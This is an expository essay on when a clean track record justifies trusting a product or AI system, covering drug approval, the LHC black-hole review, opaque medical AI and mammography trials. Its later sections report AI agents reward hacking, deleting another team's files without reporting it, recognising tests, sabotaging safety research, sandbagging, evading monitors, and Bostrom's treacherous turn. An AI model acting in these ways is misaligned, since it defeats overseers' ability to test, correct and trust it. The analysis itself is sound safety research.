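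The amount of evidence needed to reject a product also depends on what people would lose without it. Suppose the product in the example prevents one equally serious injury in every 10,000 uses. Its expected harm exceeds its benefit if the chance that it is harmful is above 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of causing one injury per 1,000 uses is equivalent to one injury per 10,000. At 16 per cent, an assessor should reject it, although it is probably harmless. If it instead prevents one injury in every 2,000 uses, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the assessor should accept it even before anyone has used it.

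Rejecting every suspect product can therefore lead to more deaths and injuries than it prevents. Suppose that 100 products each prevent one injury in 2,000 uses, that each has a 16 per cent chance of being harmful, and that people would use each a million times. Rejecting all of them would avoid about 16,000 injuries but allow 50,000 that the products would have prevented.

Concern about delay has changed policy. After Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, manufacturers and patients' groups complained that approval had become slower and more expensive. The complaints grew during the AIDS crisis, and the FDA created its accelerated approval route in 1992. In 2011 it used that route to approve crizotinib, a lung cancer drug, for patients whose tumours depended on a particular protein. The evidence was a well-understood mechanism and two trials without comparison groups, in which tumours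 shrank in 50 and 61 per cent of patients. A randomised trial confirmed that the drug gave patients more time before their cancer got worse, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2013. The accelerated route had let patients receive it about two years sooner.

A wrong rejection is harder to discover than a wrong approval. Using a harmful product may eventually reveal the harm, but a safe product that nobody is allowed to use never gets a record. Limited approval with careful follow-up can reduce both errors if the harm is survivable and appears soon enough to notice, but a catastrophe that could kill everyone meets neither condition.

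### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Nobody could run a trial. CERN, the laboratory that operates the collider, asked five physicists to review the danger.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with a mechanistic argument. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the collider cannot make black holes because gravity between particles is far too weak. Some speculative theories add extra dimensions of space in which gravity might be strong enough. But quantum mechanics implies that a black hole formed from particles can also decay back into particles. Stephen Hawking had independently argued that all black holes lose energy by radiation, so a microscopic one would vanish almost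 at once. Physicists broadly accept Hawking's argument, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation.

The review therefore also considers what would happen if black holes did not decay. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, often collide with more energy than the collider can produce. More than 3 × 10^22 such particles have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the collider's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

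The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than this number suggests. A cosmic ray strikes an almost stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast, and an electrically neutral black hole could pass straight through the planet. The collider's beams meet head-on, so its products tend to move slowly and could remain in the Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore good evidence about charged black holes, which would have stopped inside it, but not about neutral ones.

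White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop neutral black holes too. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would consume such a star, making the most pessimistic assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. Astronomers observe white dwarfs that are a billion years old or more, and cosmic rays would have destroyed them long ago if dangerous black holes were possible. This evidence also avoids the selection effect that weakens arguments from the Earth's survival, because astronomers would still be alive to see a distant star explode.

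Giddings and Mangano had to choose carefully which stars to use as evidence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, explains that a neutron star's magnetic field can slow cosmic rays until they collide with less energy than the collider's beams. Some white dwarfs have the same problem, and others may not be dense enough to trap a black hole. The argument therefore depends on particular white dwarfs whose mass, age and other properties astronomers have measured. Giddings and Mangano could identify this relevant part of the record only through a mechanistic analysis.

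The two arguments protect against each other's failure, because Giddings and Mangano allowed for the theory of decay being wrong. Ord and colleagues point out, however, that no argument can fully allow for its own errors. The arguments are also not completely independent, because both use the same theories of extra dimensions and Mangano worked on both documents. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, but a flaw in the first raised the chance of a flaw in the second to 10 per cent, both would be flawed in one case in 1,000, ten times as often as if the flaws were unrelated.

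Even if both failed, a disaster would need several more unlikely conditions, which the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists. Extra dimensions would have to exist and have very peculiar properties. Black holes would also have to lose their electric charge through a process closely related to Hawking radiation, even though Hawking radiation itself did not occur.

Ellis and colleagues combined theory and observation in the same way for strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Collisions between heavy nuclei reach more than a trillion degrees, and a strangelet would be about as likely to form there as an ice cube in a furnace. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, has also survived billions of years of similar collisions. That comparison relied on the assumption that the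 iron nuclei common in cosmic rays and lunar rock behave like the gold and lead nuclei used in accelerators. Later experiments with copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, supported this. The physicists also planned to check the theory behind their estimate of strangelet formation at the collider itself, where the first thousand heavy-nucleus collisions would be enough for an initial test.

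The CERN committee, which included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, endorsed the review. It considered the argument from white dwarfs valid at the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, but said physicists would have to do further work before relying on it for a much more powerful machine.

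## Does an opaque AI system need to be explained if its record is good?

The physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider had both a theory of why it was safe and a record from old stars, but AI developers often have only a record. Most current AI relies on deep learning, in which a training program adjusts the numerical settings of a network of simple calculations until its answers match the labels on a large number of examples. Engineers do not write the rules that turn, say, an X-ray into a diagnosis. They can read every setting, but the settings do not amount to reasons that a doctor could follow. Such a system is called opaque, or a "black box".

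### The argument from lithium

Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can explain. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century without knowing why it works, and they gave people aspirin for decades before researchers understood how it relieves pain.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler AI models a "lethal prejudice". He thinks patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows how it works. If the most accurate diagnostic system is opaque, a hospital that chooses a simpler, less accurate one will miss more disease. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* sets out this argument and then disputes it.

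Medical history has good examples for his argument besides the heartbeat drugs. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed the theory was false.

London's argument holds only if doctors use an opaque system solely for the task on which researchers have tested it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It correctly rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their risk. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which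 they could see and change the weight on asthma.

London can reply that nobody should have used the network to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested it for that. But testing it for that would have meant sending people with both asthma and pneumonia home to see what happened. Reading the model revealed the danger without harming anyone.

### How far the comparison holds

Lithium suits London's argument unusually well. A tablet made today contains the same salt as the tablets in the early trials, and patients' bodies are similar enough for results in some to be a guide to others. Doctors can also tell when a patient is at risk of lithium poisoning by measuring the level in their blood, which they can do without knowing how the drug affects mood.

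A developer can change an AI system overnight, and even an unchanged system can fail when the patients or the hospital's records change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, cites a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

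Some people also have reasons to fool an AI system. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) describes how students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Researchers have used similar tricks on software that judges whether skin lesions are cancerous, and a dishonest clinic could do the same to claim insurance payments. The closest parallel in medicine is probably an antibiotic, which can lose its effect as bacteria adapt to it.

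Some philosophers respond to the lithium case by arguing that a doctor can know why a patient should take lithium without knowing how the drug works. She can check how often it helped in trials and whether her patient resembles the participants. But if an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may not know whether the recommendation was based on the patient's age, test results or something irrelevant. These philosophers would still let a doctor use an opaque system's suggestion if she can confirm it herself, as a writer checks a spellchecker's correction, or if the patient is desperately ill and has little to lose.

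This reply is strong against a system that recommends treatments no trial has tested for the patient's condition. It is much weaker against a system that has had its own trial, because the doctor can look up who took part and how often the system was right, as she can for lithium. She has no explanation of the mechanism in either case, but she needs a description of the patients to whom the record applies.

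Explanations also have uses apart from safety. A patient may find it easier to accept a frightening diagnosis, or to continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects, if the doctor can explain the reasons.

### From accuracy to better care

Hatherley and colleagues object that a more accurate system can leave patients worse off, because patients benefit only if doctors use its answers well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, and are more likely to do so when they find the algorithm opaque.

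Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone find 70 of every 100 cancers. An opaque system would find the same 70 and 20 more, and an interpretable one would find the same 70 and 15 more. If doctors accept half of the opaque system's extra findings and 80 per cent of the interpretable system's, they find 80 cancers with the opaque system and 82 with the interpretable one. If they accept the same share from both, they find more with the opaque system. Which system is better for patients therefore depends on how doctors respond to its findings, which researchers have to measure.

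One trial suggests that an accurate system can be of little help to its users. According to Sánchez, doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74 per cent and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Opacity is probably not the only reason the doctors gained so little, since GPT-4 can explain its answers in plain language, though its explanations may not match its internal calculations.

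Explanations can also mislead. Software can highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, but Hatherley and colleagues point out that this gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change her mind. Such explanations usually come from a second program that only approximates the first, so either program could mislead her.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that hospitals usually don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. She says that simple models are often as accurate as deep networks when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, and that developers rarely try hard enough to build them. If she is right, London's argument applies to fewer cases, because a hospital would have no reason to accept an opaque system when an equally accurate interpretable one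 exists.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Mammography gives London's view its best support. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each woman's breast X-ray. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. The software, Transpara, is opaque because it uses a deep neural network. It marked suspicious areas and scored each X-ray for risk. Radiologists read X-rays with low or intermediate scores once and those with high scores twice, which cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

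| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators were mainly concerned with the second row, the cancers that appear between screenings. These are often aggressive, and there would be more of them if the AI led radiologists to overlook tumours. The investigators decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent above the rate under the standard procedure. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the new procedure passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces these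 cancers, because chance could easily explain a difference of about 82 cases against 93.

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent is hard to interpret because most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if women screened with AI had developed cancers between screenings at the same rate as the standard group, the share would have been about 78 per cent. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the rest would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those women would do harm without benefit. The share rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is mildly reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless.

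The trial did not measure unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, its senior investigator, says in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of cancers found between screenings is a very good stand-in for deaths. That rate is closer to what matters to patients than the extra heartbeats that misled cardiologists, but two years is a short time to judge the effect on survival.

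Within those limits, the trial justifies a Swedish screening programme in using this software in this way, without an explanation of how the network recognises a tumour. But the investigators had to understand breast cancer to know that they should count the cancers that appeared between screenings, and how long to wait for them.

Using the software differently would require more evidence. The trial used version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so a later version would need to be compared with that one. The cardiologist Eric Topol wants AI to become part of all mammography, but notes that in the United States only one radiologist usually reads each X-ray. The savings and errors there might therefore be different.

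The mix of patients affects an AI system's record too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 X-rays, half of them from women with cancer. The AI's developers had calibrated it for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, so the share they detected fell from 81 to 75 per cent. However, they raised far fewer false alarms. The experiment was artificial, but it is a reason not to apply the Swedish result to a clinic where many patients have symptoms.

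The Swedish record also reflects the combined work of the software and the radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every X-ray. If radiologists lose skill, the record becomes a poorer guide to future results. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI became worse at finding bowel growths without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. But a trial whose radiologists learned their work without AI could not have revealed such an effect.

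### Unexplained systems that interact

According to the patient leaflet for the wakefulness drug Provigil, nobody knows how its active ingredient, modafinil, works. Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, opens his essay with this example of what he calls "intellectual debt", using answers before anyone can explain them. He thinks the practice is often worthwhile, since only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation, but he worries about what happens as unexplained successes pile up.

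Drugs that are safe alone can be dangerous together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Without knowing how the drugs work, researchers have little basis for choosing which pairs to test. Zittrain expects the same problem with AI systems, which increasingly use one another's outputs. Each system may have a good record, but those records don't cover how the systems behave together.

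He illustrates this with two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 one seller's program priced a biology textbook at 99.83 per cent of a rival's price, while the rival's program priced it at about 127 per cent of the first seller's. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round. At that rate a $100 book would take 41 rounds to pass $1.7 million, roughly the price when a biologist noticed it.

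The example supports Zittrain's worry about combinations of systems better than his worry about missing explanations. Anyone could have understood either pricing rule, and the biologist worked out both from a few days' prices. The sellers had not tested the two programs together. But understanding the rules did make the fault easy to find, and it would have been harder to diagnose in two opaque systems.

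Zittrain also argues that a theory gives people early warning when conditions change, because its predictions start to fail. People with only a record can watch for rising error rates, but those rates rise only after errors have happened. He proposes a public register of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can investigate the riskiest ones first.

### Are human experts opaque too?

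Radiologists often can't say exactly what made a shadow look suspicious, and nobody can find out by examining their brains. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and co-authors, who note that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If we trust doctors anyway, it may be a double standard to demand fuller explanations from software.

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in an AI system. Shen points out that people bet on a chess player because of past games without understanding how the player thinks, and that doctors trust heart monitors without knowing how they work. Shen thinks people need instead to be able to run the system as often as they like and see what it does.

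One answer is that people's eyes and brains develop in much the same way, and people have long experience of judging one another's judgement. We can therefore assess a new radiologist by more than her own record, because thousands of earlier radiologists with similar brains and training have shown which mistakes to expect. A new neural network has no such background, and it may make mistakes that no human ever has, such as taking a cat for guacamole.

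Bayes' rule shows why this can justify asking more of the machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 qualified radiologists has a dangerous blind spot, compared with 1 in 5 new AI models. One radiologist and one model pass a test that detects 90% of blind spots. The chance that the radiologist still has a blind spot is about 1 in 1,000, while for the model it is about 1 in 40. An assessor can therefore apply the same rule to both and still want more evidence about the model.

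But this argument calls for more evidence, which need not be an explanation. A model can overcome a poor starting point by passing enough well-chosen tests, as the mammography software largely has for its one task. Doctors make errors too, and Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about one in twenty adults in the United States each year.

Shen stresses that software is also easier to test than a radiologist. A tester can run the same program on thousands of cases, then run it again on the same cases with one detail changed, whereas a radiologist gets tired and remembers the first reading. But every copy of the software makes the same mistakes. If a hundred hospitals employ different radiologists, one radiologist's blind spot harms some patients at one hospital, while a blind spot in software they all use harms patients at every hospital at once.

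Unlimited testing helps only if testers think of the right cases. GS Yuasa could have driven nails through any number of 787 batteries without learning what the missing ground wire would do. Shen accepts that looking inside a model can require less data than testing alone, and that it helps when nobody has specified exactly what the system should do. Nobody can fully specify what a general assistant should do, because people use it for almost anything.

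### How people come to trust AI in practice

Most people who use AI never read a trial or an explanation and rely on their own experience instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users let Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on their computers, work without asking permission. By default it asks before each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40 per cent.

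Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent, but by stepping in when something went wrong instead of checking every action. That is plausible, though the interruptions don't show that users would catch a serious harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic used Claude to classify these reasons, and its figures cover only one company's product. Users who had bad early experiences may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

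By the 3/n rule, a user's record of 750 sessions without a serious failure shows only that such failures probably happen in fewer than 1 session in 250. That rate may be low enough for mistakes that are easy to reverse, and Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions in a separate sample of business and developer use were irreversible. It is not low enough for deleting a company's only copy of its data. A user who gives blanket approval and stops reading each action is also less likely to notice a subtle error, so the clean record grows faster while each session adds less evidence.

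Doctors can trust AI too much as well as too little. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the software's suggestions were wrong, and one in which training in how AI works did not prevent this.

Organisations accept different grounds for trust. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Some organisations rely on measured results alone. A manager at an airline crew-scheduling company pointed out that airlines had used optimisation software for decades although crew members could not see why it gave them a particular roster. Other organisations rely on staged testing and risk analysis, on keeping errors within agreed statistical limits, or on containing the AI so that its errors can do little damage.

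Trust based on results alone works best when mistakes show up quickly. The crew-planning manager found AI most useful for reorganising schedules during disruptions, where users see the outcome within seconds, and least useful for monthly plans, where they wait weeks. The interviews are too few to show how common each approach is, but they include a case where engineers trusted a system more than their evidence justified. They gave an underwater vehicle, worth $5 million, more autonomy without repeating their controlled tests. On its next test it went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency shut-off stopped it.

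## What does a good record say about an AI system that changes and may notice tests?

Lithium's record has kept its value because the drug does not change and acts the same whether or not a researcher is watching. When engineers gave the underwater vehicle more autonomy, that single change meant its earlier tests were no longer a guide. General AI models change far more, as developers replace them within months or weeks and users give the new ones bigger tasks and more powers. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently outside it.

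### Records a few weeks long

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September (Zeeb, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). The first two were each Google's newest Flash model for about three weeks, so if either had a fault that took a month to discover, Google would already have released its successor.

This matters more because models from the same developer seem to behave differently, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) gets a good result by cheating. The testers put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and run every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents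 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
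| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan dates Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is eleven weeks older, cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. These are different products, so the figures don't measure how much any one model changed, but a customer who judged 3.8 Flash by Neon's score would have been badly wrong.

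A good result on one kind of test is also weak evidence of how a system will do on another. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page. Attacks succeeded only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time against two other Gemini 4 models, compared with 94.3 per cent against the worst model in the test.

Even for a single model and a single kind of misbehaviour, the measured rate depends on the test. CheatBench, a cheating test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 per cent, the lowest rate of any model, while Gray Swan's test put it at 4.1 per cent (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). The two tests roughly agree on which developers do well and badly, so the ranking of developers is better evidence than the rates. Neither test can separate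 models as close as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. This prevents memorisation from inflating a score, but it does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

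The formula for crediting an old version's miles to a new one requires believing that the new version is no worse. A shared brand name is no evidence of that, so each model needs its own tests.

### New tasks and new powers

AI agents can now do work they recently couldn't. According to IT Brew, the best agent a year ago could complete 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance jobs to an acceptable standard, and the best agents now complete about a fifth. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reports that agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

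This reduces the effective exposure of the older record. An agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't do the kind of harm that takes a week of competent work. Its clean record is partly due to its incompetence, and a more competent successor lacks that protection.

In April 2026 Anthropic held its Claude Mythos model back from general release because it could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Earlier Claude models could not do this on nearly the same scale, so years of conversations with them provided little evidence about what a model with that ability would do.

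Mythos made fewer mistakes than its predecessors. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi points out that the model could still do more damage, because people would give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. Anthropic likewise said that its best-behaved model could also have the most dangerous failures. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per task is five times as high.

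Agents also complete far more tasks than people do. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target for cheating should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that meets ten opportunities a day and cheats on 0.8 per cent of them will cheat about once every 12 days. Agents probably meet fewer such opportunities in real work than in tests designed to include them, but a company may run thousands of agents.

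Good behaviour in one kind of task may not extend to another. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage code for the researchers' own safety study. After further training based on human feedback, meant to correct this, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming (The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*), so a record of its conversations alone would have looked excellent.

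### Models that recognise tests

A bridge doesn't change when an inspector arrives, but an AI system might if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Models from early 2025 did this well, though not as well as people. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92.

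A model's ability to recognise a test does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety testing group, and OpenAI looked into this in 2025. They trained models to reason about a written policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that such remarks made covert actions less likely, and that covert actions became more common when the remarks were absent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

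According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A model might also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming on tests of them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is bad, meaning that it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. The model then completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving.

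| Share of tests a bad model would recognise | Tests it would take to be real | Chance that a bad model passes all 1,000 | Chance that the model is bad, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% | Under 0.001% |
| 80% | 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 9% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 10% |

The tests remain useful as long as the model mistakes a fair number of them for real situations. A model that recognised four tests in five would probably still be caught by the others. But assessors don't know which row applies, and it may differ from harm to harm. A test that offers an agent the chance to do something catastrophic is probably easier to recognise as staged than one about a badly written email.

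Records from real use avoid some of this difficulty because the situations are real. But nobody checks most of what a model does in real use, so people are less likely to notice a harm.

### What a model learns from its grader

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so a clean record under those conditions doesn't show which kind the developers have trained.

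In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whether a model cares about what its developers want or follows the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor. The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model cares about what its developers want, and the second should if the model follows the grader.

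They tried this on two checkpoints, versions that OpenAI had saved earlier and later in a single training run of o3.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint followed the grader much more closely. An assessor who tested both checkpoints only where they expected honesty to be rewarded would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and concluded that the model was becoming more trustworthy.

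Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style in which neither option was better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during the run. The results changed little when the documents instead set users against company leaders. The method also picked out the right party when tested on models that the researchers had trained to please a known one.

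They used invented documents because telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well. When GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, was told that the grader and users wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users would prefer.

The two o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. All the experiments involved programming, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The experiments still give direct evidence that more training can make a model's good behaviour depend more on the reward it expects. Safety training may reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may only teach the model what graders reward in the situations it covers.

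### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the same problem. He imagined decades in which AI systems run vehicles and weapons, and sometimes crash or kill the wrong people. Investigators find each time that the system was not smart enough, and smarter systems have fewer accidents. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, and people who predict disaster are repeatedly wrong. Developers then build a system that could outwit them, test it in a closed environment, and release it because it behaves perfectly.

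Bostrom objects that a system with harmful goals would also behave perfectly under this procedure if it understood its position. If it misbehaved while weak, its developers would shut it down or alter it, whereas cooperating would bring it more power. It would turn on them only when they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. A good system and a patient bad one are equally likely to produce a clean record, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the odds between them. Russell's chicken was also misled by a good record, but the man feeding it wasn't trying to mislead it.

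The turn doesn't have to involve deceit. Bostrom also imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, the best way to do this is useful work. Once it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, that works better. The AI had the same goal all along, and its earlier good behaviour was a sincere attempt to achieve it.

The argument assumes that the system has goals that reach beyond its current task, enough foresight to wait, and enough skill to hide its intentions from the beginning. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a model would probably develop such intentions before it could hide them well. Tests during that period would catch it, so passing them would be real evidence of good intentions.

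Current models often reveal that they are cheating. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. But Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can also teach models to evade monitors. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides cheating better. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same testing software. By November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. The two tests differ, and the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's training improved, but we cannot rule out from the figures alone that the newer model is better at spotting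 tests.

### Learning by stages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. They therefore reject the idea that a system would go from the laboratory to great power in one step. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand each round of testing only as fast as safety allowed.

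This is a good answer to the fear that an AI will disastrously misunderstand its instructions, because a system that takes orders too literally will do so in small matters too. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, whose hypothetical system deliberately passes every early stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They can also put defences outside the model, such as financial controls and secure computer networks, which work whatever the model's intentions are. These outside defences are the strongest part of their reply because they don't depend on the model's record.

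The evidence on how well the stages work in practice is mixed. The sepsis warning system missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why. One of the facts it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. They use the case to show why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, although hospitals had already adopted this one.

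The stages also take time, and an AI model may be replaced before it completes them. Its successor then starts at a later stage because of the older model's performance. Developers may also skip stages, since they use new models for their own work, often before the public can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hospital and aviation regulators have no authority over that work.

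### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Even if the model behaves the same in both settings, a failure that happens once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in the test and will happen thousands of times after release.

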